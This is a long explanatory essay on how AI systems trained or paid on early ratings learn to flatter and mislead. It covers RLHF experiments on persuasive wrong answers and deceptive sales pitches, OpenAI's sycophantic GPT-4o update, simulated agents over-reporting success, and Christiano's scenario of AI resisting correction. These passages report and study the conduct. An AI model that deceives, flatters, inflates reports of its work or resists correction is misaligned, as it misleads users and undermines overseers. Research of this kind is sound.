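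A larger AI model played both the customer and the rater. For hindsight training, it also simulated what happened after the purchase, and the rater was told whether the product met the requirement before comparing the assistants. The assistant was trained on 10,000 comparisons for each kind of feedback.

| Feedback used in training | Customer satisfaction (−1 to 1) | Average utility |
|---|---|---|
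| Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |

Training on immediate feedback raised satisfaction, but average utility fell to −0.71, which means that at least 71% of the simulated customers bought something that didn't meet their requirement. Hindsight feedback raised both measures during training, but satisfaction ended much lower than with immediate feedback. A developer who compared only the satisfaction scores would choose the assistant that served customers worse. Liang and colleagues found a similar conflict between satisfaction and utility when they trained assistants to recommend restaurants and online courses.

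They also tested two shopping assistants on 200 people in ten scenarios. Participants rated the assistant after deciding whether to buy. Those who bought something then learned whether it met the requirement, and everyone gave a second rating.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| First rating (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
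| Average utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Buyers who would return the product | 64% | 23% |

The two assistants' first ratings were almost identical, so a platform that collected only those ratings would have shown the assistants as equally good. The first ratings of the assistant trained on immediate feedback had no significant relationship with utility. But the participants weren't spending their own money, and might have asked more questions if they had been.

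### How much hindsight is enough?

The simulated consequences don't have to be very accurate. When the assistant's own, smaller model simulated them, the trained assistant still achieved an average utility of 0.12. Liang and colleagues explain that the simulation doesn't depend on what the assistant told the customer. Exaggeration may raise her expectations of the television, but it doesn't improve the simulated television.

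Someone still has to know what would make a purchase successful. The researchers had a table of every product's features, but nobody has a similar table of the customers that twenty blog posts will bring in. Someone could use a simulation to guess, but training would then favor posts that did well by that guess.

People giving feedback in hindsight can also overlook alternatives. In another example, a customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $950 and $770, but the assistant trained with hindsight mentioned only the $950 one. She bought it, for a utility of 0.81. It did what she needed, so she had no reason to complain and couldn't tell that a cheaper model would have been enough. The researchers also trained an assistant with feedback from raters who had full information, which can expose this kind of fault.

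The rater also has to wait, or simulate, long enough. Liang and colleagues prove that ratings get closer to the true value as hindsight covers a longer period. If a website's results are steady and its owner gives each month 90% as much weight as the one before, the first six months make up only 47% of the total value. A rater who checked after six months would approve the AI articles that Lily Ray studied if their traffic collapsed in the second year.

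The assistants in these experiments were small models from 2023 and 2024, and simulated raters provided all the training feedback. To check the raters, the researchers showed each of ten scenarios to 30 people. The simulated rater matched the majority's preference in all ten, and its purchases matched people's 95% of the time. This agreement is encouraging, but ten shopping scenarios are a small sample. The experiments show that training on immediate ratings can harm customers when the assistant knows something they don't, but they don't show how often this happens in commercial models.

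### Wrong answers that people believe

Wen and colleagues studied whether RLHF makes errors harder for people to detect. They hired 35 evaluators on Upwork to check answers to questions about long passages, and ten students to check computer programs. Each evaluator had three minutes per answer or ten minutes per program, and earned more for correct judgments.

After training, evaluators approved more of the model's work, but its accuracy barely changed. The researchers then looked at questions the model got wrong both before and after training. With a reward model based on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare AI answers, evaluators accepted 46.7% of these wrong answers before training and 70.2% afterwards. For wrong programs, the figure rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. Evaluators spent about as long on the work as before, so carelessness doesn't explain the change.

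The trained model's wrong answers contained fewer contradictions and more convincing invented evidence. Its programs were harder to read but often passed the few simple tests that evaluators wrote. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program was also wrong, but it passed 58.3% of the full set and its error was easier to find.

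Later work casts doubt on whether ordinary RLHF would have done this. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll) found that the training code had cut the passages so short that 86–88% of the questions were unanswerable. The reward model hadn't received the passages at all, so it could reward a persuasive argument but couldn't check whether it was true.

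Chandna and colleagues reran the Chatbot Arena version with full passages, a newer model and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance. They didn't rerun the other two versions or repeat the human study. The code for the programming task had a similar but less serious fault, cutting off roughly a third of the problem descriptions. A reader commenting on *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, a forum version of the critique, reported that the AI model Fable 5 had also found cut-off inputs in the original code.

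The evaluators did accept more wrong answers, but the training that produced those answers was unusual. The experiment is still informative about cases where neither the worker nor the judge can see the relevant facts, because then the only way to earn a higher score is to be more persuasive. A writer who never sees the traffic figures and an owner who rates the posts on the first day are in much the same position. The rerun suggests that training on ratings can make answers more accurate when the facts are available.

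Chandna and colleagues agree that optimizing for human approval creates an incentive to mislead. But they distinguish between feedback from paid annotators, which standard RLHF uses, and feedback from users, which they say has already led to misleading behavior in commercial systems.

### Sales pitches for simulated customers

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models to compete for customers by writing sales pitches for electronics sold on Amazon. They instructed the models to stay true to the product descriptions. GPT-4o-mini played 20 customers, who chose between pairs of pitches, and the researchers trained the models on the winning pitches. In a second version, the models also learned to predict the customers' comments.

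When El and Zou trained Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on winning sales pitches alone, sales rose by 6.3%, meaning that customers chose the trained model's pitch over the original model's 56.3% of the time instead of 50%. Deceptive pitches rose by 5.7%. When they added customers' comments to the training, sales rose by 5.9% and deceptive pitches by 14.0%. El and Zou report the 6.3% increase in sales alongside the 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, although the two figures come from different training methods.

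The 14.0% is also a relative increase: the share of deceptive pitches rose from 2.28% to 2.60%, or about three more in a test of 1,024 products. GPT-4o checked the pitches for deception three times. In two rounds it flagged 2.54% both before and after training, so the whole increase came from the remaining round.

The evidence is stronger for a second set of simulated customers, described only by details such as age and income. With the same training method, the share of deceptive pitches to these customers rose from 2.44% to 3.58%, and every round of checks after training found more deception than any round before training. One pitch from the main experiment said a watch case was made of soft, flexible silicone, although the product description didn't mention silicone.

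Whether deception sold the products is less clear. With the first audience, the other model, Alibaba's Qwen3 8B, produced 57% more deceptive pitches after training on the winning ones, but its sales hardly changed. In a similar experiment with social media posts, Qwen invented more figures after training and Llama invented fewer.

El and Zou also showed pairs of pitches to 38 people, who preferred the trained Llama model's version in 56.2% of 925 choices, so its pitches appealed to people as well as to simulated customers. But the participants never received a product, so they couldn't discover that a claim about it was false and return the product.

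Simulated audiences are useful for testing whether a particular training signal can push a model away from customers' interests, because researchers can repeat the training and check every claim against the facts. El and Zou acknowledge that real users can draw on outside knowledge and penalize fabrications, so simulations are much less useful for estimating how often real customers would notice a false claim. AI judges' preferences may also differ from people's, as they did on flattery in Bharadwaj and colleagues' study. The simulation would be more realistic if people shopped through AI agents, because the seller's pitch would then have to persuade another AI.

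### How training differs from a freelance market

A freelance market and an AI training process both reward work based on early ratings. If clients choose writers who sacrifice substance for appearance, a reward model fitted to those choices will reward an AI for doing the same.

Comparisons do avoid one weakness of star ratings, which is that a client can give every freelancer five stars out of kindness. A rater who compares two answers has to reject one, so raters can be critical, like the sponsors of logo contests. They also don't have to worry about harming anyone's career.

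Reputation gives a market more chances to correct early mistakes. In Liang and colleagues' human study, the two assistants got similar first ratings, but their second ratings differed by more than a point. Returning customers and their friends could act on that difference, but training on immediate feedback can't account for it because customers rate the assistant before they find out how well it served them. However, much of a freelancer's reputation also comes from early ratings.

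Liability can also make the seller pay for a bad outcome. If 64% of a shop's buyers returned their televisions, the shop would soon have a reason to retrain its assistant. El and Zou note that US law prohibits deceptive sales practices, which could cover an invented claim about silicone. Refunds and lawsuits don't affect a reward model unless developers add them to the training. Liability is often weak in freelance markets too.

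Clients can leave a seller who disappoints them, as many of the business owners in Backlinko's SEO survey had done. Paid raters can quit too, but they don't suffer the consequences of a bad answer, so their quitting is weak evidence of its quality. Users who do suffer the consequences can switch to another AI, and developers can withdraw a model, as OpenAI did with an overly flattering GPT-4o update in April 2025. These market pressures act on the developer and affect the model only if the developer changes how it trains the model.

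Training also works much faster than a freelance market. The Upwork freelancers that Siddiq and Zhang followed averaged about 46 contracts each in a little over five years. Liang and colleagues' assistants learned from 10,000 comparisons, and training typically took one or two days. A model that learns to please clients in ways that harm them can affect everyone who uses it, not just one writer's clients. But a developer who discovers the problem can retrain the model for all users at once, whereas a freelance platform would have to change the habits of thousands of writers.

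## Do users and competition reward AI that flatters?

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered people too much. OpenAI and several journalists have since described how this happened, making it the best-documented case of a commercial AI learning from its users' approval to flatter them.

### The version that users came back to

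OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, including whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. The new signal and other changes had each looked beneficial on their own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

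The update did well in OpenAI's standard tests. The company then ran an A/B test, which compares how different groups of users respond to different versions, and the small group who tried the update seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy that could have confirmed their doubts, and it released the update because of the positive signals from users. It later called this the wrong decision.

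Four OpenAI employees told the New York Times that, in the A/B test, users preferred this version's answers and were more likely to come back to it daily (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*). The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone warned that this version was too eager to validate people and keep them talking, but OpenAI gave more weight to the test results.

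OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25, and users complained right away. One mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". OpenAI changed the model's instructions on Sunday night and began restoring an earlier version on Monday.

### Did the market cause the fault or correct it?

Users' approval contributed to the flattery both during training and when OpenAI relied on the A/B test. Commercial pressure doesn't explain everything, though. Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022, so a company in the same market could have looked for the problem.

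The figures on daily return are more worrying than the thumbs-up data. A repeat order from a freelancer's client often reflects how the earlier work turned out, but a user who returns to ChatGPT because it praised her business plan counts the same as one who returns because it found the plan's flaw. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes the model's flattery to too much focus on short-term feedback and says the company will give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That would help only if users become less satisfied as the consequences of the flattery appear.

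Users may also have preferred GPT-4o for reasons unrelated to its abilities. The Wall Street Journal's *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google* reports that OpenAI had trained it partly on users' choices in head-to-head comparisons, which ChatGPT showed millions of times a day. Early versions that relied heavily on these choices did little better on internal tests of science and reasoning. Those tests don't cover everything people want from a chatbot, but the results don't suggest that users preferred the model because its answers were better.

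OpenAI corrected the model quickly, in response to complaints rather than lost sales. One possible reason the public objected to a model that A/B testers had liked is that each tester saw only the praise for her own ideas, while people on social media could see that ChatGPT praised everyone's. Blatant flattery also makes people uneasy. Kristian Hammond, a computer science professor, told The Information that the model reminded him of Eddie Haskell, the boy in the sitcom *Leave It to Beaver* who compliments his friend's mother a little too smoothly.

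Public complaints are much less likely to correct mild flattery or flattery that harms only a few people. OpenAI restored a version from late March, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, and three of the people died. These cases can't show how often ChatGPT caused or worsened a crisis, but an A/B test would probably have missed such harm. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which would be about 70 people in a test of 100,000. Even if all of them had stopped using ChatGPT, the share of users who returned would have fallen by at most 0.07 percentage points. Some people in crisis used it for hours every day.

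Customers later pushed OpenAI back toward a warmer model. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which was less validating and better at recognizing distress. Some users said it was colder and that they had lost a friend. Platformer reported a user backlash against the decision to cut off GPT-4o immediately. In October Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo with a goal of raising daily users by 5% before the end of the year. OpenAI let users choose a friendlier personality, and according to Fortune (2026), it considered the demand for GPT-4o's warmth when it developed GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.

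The number of people who wanted GPT-4o back is easy to overestimate. Sources' *OpenAI’s 4o Valentine’s breakup* reports that only about 0.1% of ChatGPT's users still used it when OpenAI retired it in February 2026, although many people never change the default model. That same week, Anthropic ran Super Bowl advertisements that mocked sycophancy, so at least one rival thought it could win customers by promising less of it.

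### Two experiments with opposite results

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied advice about personal conflicts. They found that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged all of these writers to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them in 51% of cases.

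They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being in one of these disputes and read a reply that either endorsed or criticized what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with an AI for eight rounds. One version of the AI endorsed users' actions about as often as commercial models do, and the other disapproved.

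After the live conversations, people who had talked to the endorsing AI rated themselves 25% more in the right than the other participants did, and were 10% less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated the AI's answers about 9% higher, trusted it more and said they were 13% more likely to use it again. Some participants described sycophantic models as "objective" or "honest".

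They gave these ratings before seeing how the relationship turned out. A man who loses a friend because he never apologized might think less of the advice six months later, if he connects it to the loss. The ratings may therefore overstate how loyal users would be in the long run.

Flattery affected people's judgments through what the AI endorsed, not how warmly it wrote. When Cheng and colleagues varied the tone between warm and machine-like, the tone made no significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. A company whose customers miss GPT-4o could therefore offer them a friendly style without telling them they are right. Telling people that a reply came from an AI made them trust it less, but the reply influenced them just as much.

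In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) studied 1,500 people and 30 kinds of decision, mostly from economics. In one task, participants had $3 and could send some of it to a stranger. The experimenters would double any money sent, but there was a 10% chance that it would be lost on the way. Other tasks included dividing money between savings and shares, estimating a tax bill and rating a public policy.

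Each participant said which way they were leaning, then either decided alone or talked to an AI for a few minutes before deciding. The ordinary AI had instructions meant to mimic products such as ChatGPT. A more sycophantic version had an extra instruction to help people feel confident in their leaning. Conlon and Schwardmann wanted to know whether the AI would push people further the way they already leaned, which would widen the gap between those leaning in opposite directions. Of the 249 researchers they surveyed, 82% expected it to.

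| | Ordinary AI | More sycophantic AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of its points that supported the user's leaning | 62% | 77% |
| Change in the gap, compared with no AI (standard deviations) | −0.22 | −0.03 |

Conversations with the ordinary AI closed roughly a fifth of the gap, even though the AI gave people more reasons for their own view than against it. Without AI, the gap was about one standard deviation (a measure of how widely people's choices vary). With the more sycophantic AI, the change was too small to distinguish from zero.

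On tasks with a right answer, people's accuracy improved by 0.12 standard deviations, which is better evidence that the ordinary AI helped than a narrower gap is. A narrower gap isn't always an improvement, since there is no correct amount to send to a stranger.

Participants also liked the more sycophantic AI slightly less. On five-point scales, they rated it 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable. They were 1.5 percentage points less likely to choose it for a later conversation, though this difference could more easily be due to chance than the other two.

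### Why the experiments differ

The subject matter probably explains part of the difference. Someone who has quarreled with a friend has a reason to want to be in the right and rarely finds out for certain whether they were, while someone estimating a tax bill mainly wants the right number. Conlon and Schwardmann also paid a bonus for good decisions in many of their tasks, and they acknowledge that flattery may do more harm where people's identity is at stake.

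The experiments also made different comparisons. Cheng and colleagues compared an AI that endorsed people with one that disapproved of them. They had no group without AI, so their results can't show whether people would have been better off deciding alone. They had tried a neutral AI, but people often took its replies as approval. In the live conversations, some participants may have been in the right. Conlon and Schwardmann included people who decided without AI, but they tested no AI less sycophantic than the ordinary one. Such an AI might have helped people more, and it might have been more or less popular.

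The two sets of ratings could differ because the AIs flattered people to different degrees. Suppose people like an AI best when about 60% of its points support them. They would then prefer an AI that usually endorses them to one that disapproves, as Cheng and colleagues found. They would also prefer the ordinary AI to one that supports them 77% of the time, as Conlon and Schwardmann found. A single experiment on personal conflicts could test this by comparing several degrees of flattery and including a group without AI.

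Cheng and colleagues doubt that market forces alone will reduce sycophancy, because users prefer it, while Conlon and Schwardmann find little sign that market forces are increasing it. Both could be right if competition keeps flattery near the level users like, and that level is higher than is good for them.

Conlon and Schwardmann's survey of other models fits this explanation. They sent the same 60 opening messages to 102 models from 17 companies and counted the points for and against the user's leaning. The balance has shown no significant trend since 2024. Every model gave more supporting points than opposing ones, though, so competition hasn't eliminated the bias. The survey covers only each model's first reply, so it would miss flattery that builds up over a long conversation. It could also easily miss a fault like GPT-4o's, which lasted only a few days in one product.

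Users' dislike of heavy flattery also does little to restrain companies. The more sycophantic AI had less than half the ordinary one's effect on the gap, but participants rated it only 0.07 points less useful. They rated GPT-4o 0.18 points less useful than the newer GPT-5.2. A company could therefore make its next model much more flattering and still see its ratings rise, as long as the model improved in other ways.

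Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people can benefit from a sycophantic adviser because they expect the flattery and allow for it. Suppose an AI always adds 2 points to its honest score for a blog post. A user who knows this can subtract 2 and lose nothing. If a new version adds 3, she will overrate every post by 1 until she notices. Learning to make this correction could explain why the ordinary AI narrowed the gap more for people who used AI at least weekly. But users can correct for flattery only if it is predictable. If the AI adds 4 points to a bad post and none to a good one, the two may get the same score, and even an experienced user couldn't tell them apart by it.

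### Can biased AIs cancel each other out?

Competition might also help by giving users several AIs with different biases. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, give the example of a doctor who consults AIs made by drug companies. Each company wants patients to recover but also wants to sell its own drugs. A sale for one is a lost sale for another, so if every relevant company takes part, the biases cancel out when the companies' goals are averaged.

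Their model has one user and several AI providers. Each provider has a utility function, U, which scores every outcome by how much that provider values it, and commits to a way of answering the user's questions. The user talks to the AIs and then acts. The main condition is that her own utility must be close to a mix of the providers':

user's utility ≈ w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + c

The weights w can't be negative, and c is any constant. No single provider has to share the user's goals.

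Suppose the shop owner cares only about a blog post's substance (S), not its appearance (A). One provider values S + A and another values S − A, so the second would prefer that she choose the plainer of two equally useful posts. Half of each adds up to S, so the condition holds. If the providers instead value S + A and S + 2A, every positive mix contains some A. Getting S requires subtracting the second from twice the first, which gives the second a negative weight, so the condition fails.

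Suppose the owner is choosing between two posts and would pick the polished one unless an AI explained which was more useful.

| | S | A | S + A | S − A | S + 2A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polished post | 3 | 9 | 12 | −6 | 21 |
| Useful post | 6 | 4 | 10 | 2 | 14 |

The provider that values S − A tells her the truth, because it gets 2 if she knows and −6 if she doesn't. The provider that values S + A would rather she didn't know, but it can't stop its rival from telling her. If the only providers value S + A and S + 2A, both do better when she picks the polished post, so neither has a reason to tell her the truth.

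The general proof uses the same idea. Because the user's utility is a positive mix of the providers', anything that makes her better off must also make at least one of them better off. If the providers were all hiding something she needed, one of them would gain by revealing it. So they can't all keep it hidden in equilibrium, where no provider can gain by changing its own AI alone.

Collina and colleagues prove three versions of this result. In the first, if a perfectly aligned AI could teach the user her best action, she does as well with the biased AIs as she would with the aligned one. The second allows for a user who reports her beliefs honestly and sometimes picks a slightly worse option, and it requires that an aligned AI could teach her roughly how good each option is. In the third, the user tries every AI and then uses only the best one. She does nearly as well as she would with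 an aligned AI, and this version needs no extra assumption about what the AIs can teach her.

They also tested whether such mixes exist. In one test, they treated a prompt for judging 1,000 ethical scenarios as the user's values and had a language model reword it 100 times. A mix of the resulting judgments came closer to the original prompt's judgments than those from any single rewording did. Similarly, a mix of AI models' answers to opinion polls came closer to people's answers than any single model's did. But rewording a prompt produces errors in many directions, and a poll doesn't measure what a company wants to sell.

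Political bias or loyalty to a sponsor may differ enough between AI companies to cancel out. Flattery is a harder case because the companies all earn money from pleased users, and all 102 AI models in Conlon and Schwardmann's survey leaned toward the user. The companies' goals look more like S + A and S + 2A than like goals with opposite biases. A single company that valued S alone would satisfy the condition, so no company would have to dislike polish. The owner would still have to recognize that company's advice as better. The model assumes that she understands how each AI behaves, or can find out in a trial which one serves her best, and a shop owner who can't judge a blog post may struggle to do either.

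*Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to many users with different goals. If providers can treat each user differently, a similar condition ensures that every user does about as well as they would with an aligned AI that knows only what all the providers know. If each provider must offer the same public model to everybody, this guarantee can fail completely.

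An example with invented numbers shows why. Company 1 gains 1 if the shop owner learns the truth about her posts, but loses 2 if a café owner learns the truth about his. Company 2 gains 1 if the café owner learns the truth, but loses 2 if the shop owner does. With public models, a company that tells one owner also tells the other and loses 1 overall, so both companies stay silent. With personal models, Company 1 tells only the shop owner and Company 2 tells only the café owner. Each company then loses 1 overall, which is worse than if both had stayed silent, but neither can gain by stopping alone.

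This theory leaves out a drawback of personalization. OpenAI found that ChatGPT's memory of a user sometimes made sycophancy worse, although it had no evidence of a general increase. An AI that knows the shop owner well can use that knowledge to choose the compliments she is most likely to believe, as well as the facts she needs.

### Will customers demand AI that serves them?

OpenAI's *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) gives the commercial case for optimism in a sentence: people whom ChatGPT genuinely helps will want it to do more for them and will subscribe for the long haul. Spelled out, the argument needs four premises:

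1. Customers can tell, sooner or later, whether an AI has served them.
2. Some company offers an AI that serves them better.
3. Customers can switch to it without losing too much.
4. Companies that lose customers learn why, and change how they train their models.

Whether customers can tell flattery from good help depends on what they use AI for. A program that crashes is hard to ignore, and businesses can test a coding AI before they sign a contract. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several monthly sales targets after Anthropic gained ground in coding and among business customers. Customers evidently do switch providers, though flattery may have had nothing to do with it in this case. Advice about a quarrel is much harder to judge, and part of the harm from flattering advice falls on people who aren't customers, such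 as the friend who never gets an apology.

Users may have no better AI to switch to if every company gains from pleasing its users in the same way. Switching is fairly easy for someone who asks occasional questions, but harder for someone whose chatbot remembers years of conversations, or who thinks of it as a friend. Companies also have to learn why customers leave. OpenAI changed how it uses feedback after April 2025, but it still counts how often people return as a sign that ChatGPT is useful, and the flattering version did well on that measure.

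Paul Christiano (2019) reaches a gloomier conclusion. *What failure looks like* describes a slow catastrophe in which AI gets ever better at achieving whatever people can measure, at the expense of what they care about. The part of his argument about markets goes roughly as follows.

Even without machine learning, a goal is easier to pursue when people can measure it. A company can count its daily users by tomorrow morning, but it may never know whether those users made better decisions. Machine learning widens the difference because training needs scores, and an easily measured goal supplies millions of them. The GPT-4o episode and El and Zou's experiment support both claims. El and Zou's models made more deceptive sales pitches after training on pitches that had won customers.

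Christiano expects people to cope for a while by noticing when a measure has gone wrong, improving it and adding restrictions. OpenAI did much the same when it withdrew its update, promised tests for sycophancy and gave more weight to long-term satisfaction, which is also a proxy. Christiano argues that as the economy grows more complicated, fixing the measures will become too difficult for people to reason through directly. They will have to use trial and error, and will need another measure to judge which fixes worked.

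Finally, he argues that large repairs will eventually meet resistance from everything that depends on the existing measures. In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), he said that people would have no alternative by then, and that the AI systems doing most of the world's work could stop them from undoing the changes. The users who petitioned to keep GPT-4o resisted very mildly, and OpenAI retired the model anyway. This is only weak evidence against Christiano, because his argument is about a world that depends far more heavily on AI.

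People often apply a new method too widely, get absurd results and stop, which gives some reason to doubt that they would let things go so far. In the 1950s the mathematician George Dantzig had a computer work out the best diet for him, and he did not follow its first answer, which included 500 gallons of vinegar. However, Dantzig could see at once that the answer was absurd, while Christiano's argument concerns answers that look fine.

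The researcher Carl Shulman objected in the comments on *What failure looks like* that the middle stage of this story would not last. He argued that if AI is fairly well aligned, people will use it to build better-aligned AI and to undo earlier damage, such as social media that maximizes clicks. If they have lost the power to do that, they will soon lose control altogether. Christiano, who was describing how failure would look rather than predicting it, had said earlier in the discussion that he thought people would most likely solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe.

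### Does better AI make errors easier to find?

The optimists and Christiano disagree mainly about whether customers will keep noticing when AI serves them badly. More capable AI could help them notice. The shop owner can't read four hundred competing posts or study a year of traffic figures, but an AI can do both in minutes. Companies also have a reason to expose a rival's mistakes. Collina and colleagues compare their work to AI debate, a 2018 proposal to have two AIs argue in front of a human judge, in the hope that refuting a lie is easier than telling one. Christiano also expects AI to help, because he thinks most ways of faking good results would pass through clumsy early stages, which a weaker AI could recognize.

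However, the remaining errors may be the ones people are worst at finding, as UK AISI warned about AI that does alignment research. Christiano has also written that a world can look appealing on a screen without being good, and that the gap between the two will grow.

A second AI helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose each AI misses a serious flaw in a blog post 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, both miss it only 4% of the time. If both learned from the same kind of approval and miss the same flaws, both still miss it 20% of the time, and the owner will be more confident because two AIs agreed. Conlon and Schwardmann found a uniform lean across chatbots, which suggests that a rival company's chatbot may not give her a very independent opinion. The owner might do better to ask one chatbot twice, saying first that she is inclined to order the posts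 and then that she is inclined not to. Since it tends to support whatever she says, she should end up with a fuller list of reasons on each side.

Some information doesn't exist on the day of delivery, however capable the AI is. In July, an AI with access to the shop's sales figures could tell the owner that January's posts had failed. It could also give her a persuasive explanation of why the next twenty will do better. If the company trains it on her rating of that conversation, it will probably learn to give the persuasive explanation.

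## What arrangements make payment follow results?

Some AI companies already charge for results. Intercom, which sells customer-service software, charges businesses $0.99 each time its AI agent, Fin, resolves a customer's request. The Information's *OpenAI Starts Letting Some Customers Pay Only When the AI Works* reports that OpenAI now gives some major customers a similar option. Rike and Buchanan (2026), in *Outcome Unit Gross Margin Is the Test of Outcome-Based AI Pricing*, cite a survey in which 23% of companies building AI products used outcome-based payment, up from 18% six months earlier.

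This kind of payment moves some of the risk of failure from the client to the vendor. According to Rike and Buchanan, Intercom set the price at 99 cents per resolution when it expected each one to cost $1.21, so it lost money at first. A vendor in that position has a strong reason to resolve more requests, and also to count more conversations as resolved.

### Who decides that a request is resolved?

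Sher's *Fin AI Agent outcomes* sets out Intercom's official terms. A conversation counts as resolved if the customer confirms that Fin's answer helped, or if the customer leaves after the answer without asking for more help. Intercom calls the second case an "assumed resolution" and charges the same for it. The business pays nothing if the customer asks for a person, or if Fin detects frustration and hands the conversation to a person. But it pays if a frustrated customer simply leaves, though Intercom removes the charge if that customer later returns to the same conversation for help.

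Many dissatisfied customers won't return. SHRM's *AI-Powered Customer Service Fails at Four Times the Rate of Other Tasks* reports that only 29% of consumers tell a company about a bad experience, and 30% say nothing at all. In a survey by Gartner (2026), only 27% of customers said they would try a chatbot again after a bad experience. A customer who gives up and shops elsewhere therefore looks the same on Intercom's bill as one who got a good answer.

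Zendesk, a competitor, does more checking. Under its 2024 rules, a chatbot conversation had to be inactive for 72 hours to count as resolved, and an AI evaluation had to find the answer relevant. Zendesk's *Announcing changes to AI agent reporting* (2026) distinguishes "contained" resolutions, where no human got involved, from "verified" ones, where further signals confirm that the outcome was complete and satisfactory. Clients pay only for verified resolutions, but since May 2026 both kinds have counted toward the resolution rate that clients see. If 40 of 100 conversations are verified and 30 are contained, the reported rate rises from 40% to 70% even though the service hasn't changed.

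The vendor still runs the check. *Pricing por resultado en IA* (Velasco, 2026) compares a vendor that certifies the results it charges for to a referee on the payroll. TechRadar's *Stop thinking of agents as software* reports that Zendesk uses its own AI model to verify resolutions. Info-Tech Research Group argues that clients can't check Zendesk's claim without something like Quality Score, Zendesk's own planned tool for examining every conversation.

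Survey estimates of how often AI resolves requests also depend on how they define resolution. NewtonX's *Most AI customer service deployments have a resolution problem* (2026) reports that AI alone resolved the issue for 24% of consumers. Business Journal Daily's *AI resolves issues but quietly breaks loyalty* reports 88%, but includes cases where AI passed the customer to a person. Companies that sell customer-service software sponsored both surveys.

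### When the paid result is a poor proxy

In an invented example, a business gets 1,000 customer requests and pays an AI vendor 99 cents for each one that ends without the customer asking for more help. The vendor can set its AI to answer every request or to pass those it is unsure about to staff. Each request that reaches staff costs the business $5, and each customer who leaves without a solution costs it $20 in lost trade.

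| | Answers everything | Hands over when unsure |
|---|---|---|
| Requests the AI solves | 600 | 600 |
| Requests that reach staff | 200 | 375 |
| Customers who leave without a solution | 200 | 25 |
| Reported resolution rate | 80% | 62.5% |
| Vendor's income | $792 | $619 |
| Total cost to the business | $5,792 | $2,994 |

The vendor earns more from the setting that costs the business almost twice as much, and the reported rate makes that setting look better. But answering everything would be cheaper for the business if each lost customer cost it less than about $4. The business therefore needs to know what its customers are worth to judge whether the measure suits it.

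The business could also audit some of the cases in which the customer stayed silent. *From Token-Max to Outcome-Max* (2026) includes audits and fines in its model of outcome-based payment. In this example, if the business checks one in twenty paid resolutions, a fine of more than $19.80 for each false one it finds would make the vendor lose money, on average, on false resolutions. The auditor would have to ask customers what happened, since a confident wrong answer can look correct in a transcript.

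*Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) tested payment with and without verification in a simulation. When an agent earned a bonus for reporting success and nobody checked its reports, it reported more successes without achieving more. Verification raised the success rate from 54.4% to 63.2%, but checking every task cost so much that the overall return fell. Auditing a sample, or only the most valuable tasks, would cost less.

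*Teaming Up with AI* (2026) warns that if a few companies dominate the AI market, only clients with enough bargaining power may be able to negotiate payment by results. A shop owner would probably have to accept the vendor's definition of a result.

### Paying for rankings or traffic

An SEO consultant who earns a bonus for each first-place ranking has a reason to choose phrases that hardly anyone searches for. Suppose a shop owner who sells rain jackets offers $500 per first place. The consultant could spend a year trying to rank for "rain jacket", or a week on "waxed yellow rain jacket with brass buttons". The owner can prevent this by naming the phrases in the contract, if she knows which ones her customers use. But the consultant could still buy links that raise the ranking until the bonus is paid and later lead Google to penalize the site.

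Paying a consultant for traffic removes the reason to target search phrases nobody uses, but it rewards attracting people who will never buy anything, such as those looking for jokes or lists of names. The consultant could also buy visits. A bonus for first-year traffic could reward the consultant just before the kind of collapse that Lily Ray found.

Paying the consultant for each order that comes from a search is closer to the owner's goal. But the consultant would also be paid for orders from customers who already knew the shop and searched for its name, so the contract should exclude those. The consultant's income would also depend on the owner's prices and stock, so a careful consultant might refuse the terms or charge much more for the risk. The owner could instead pay part of the fee at delivery and the rest after eighteen months if orders from search have held up. This gives the consultant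 some income during the wait and a reason to avoid methods that soon fail.

### Asking the client again

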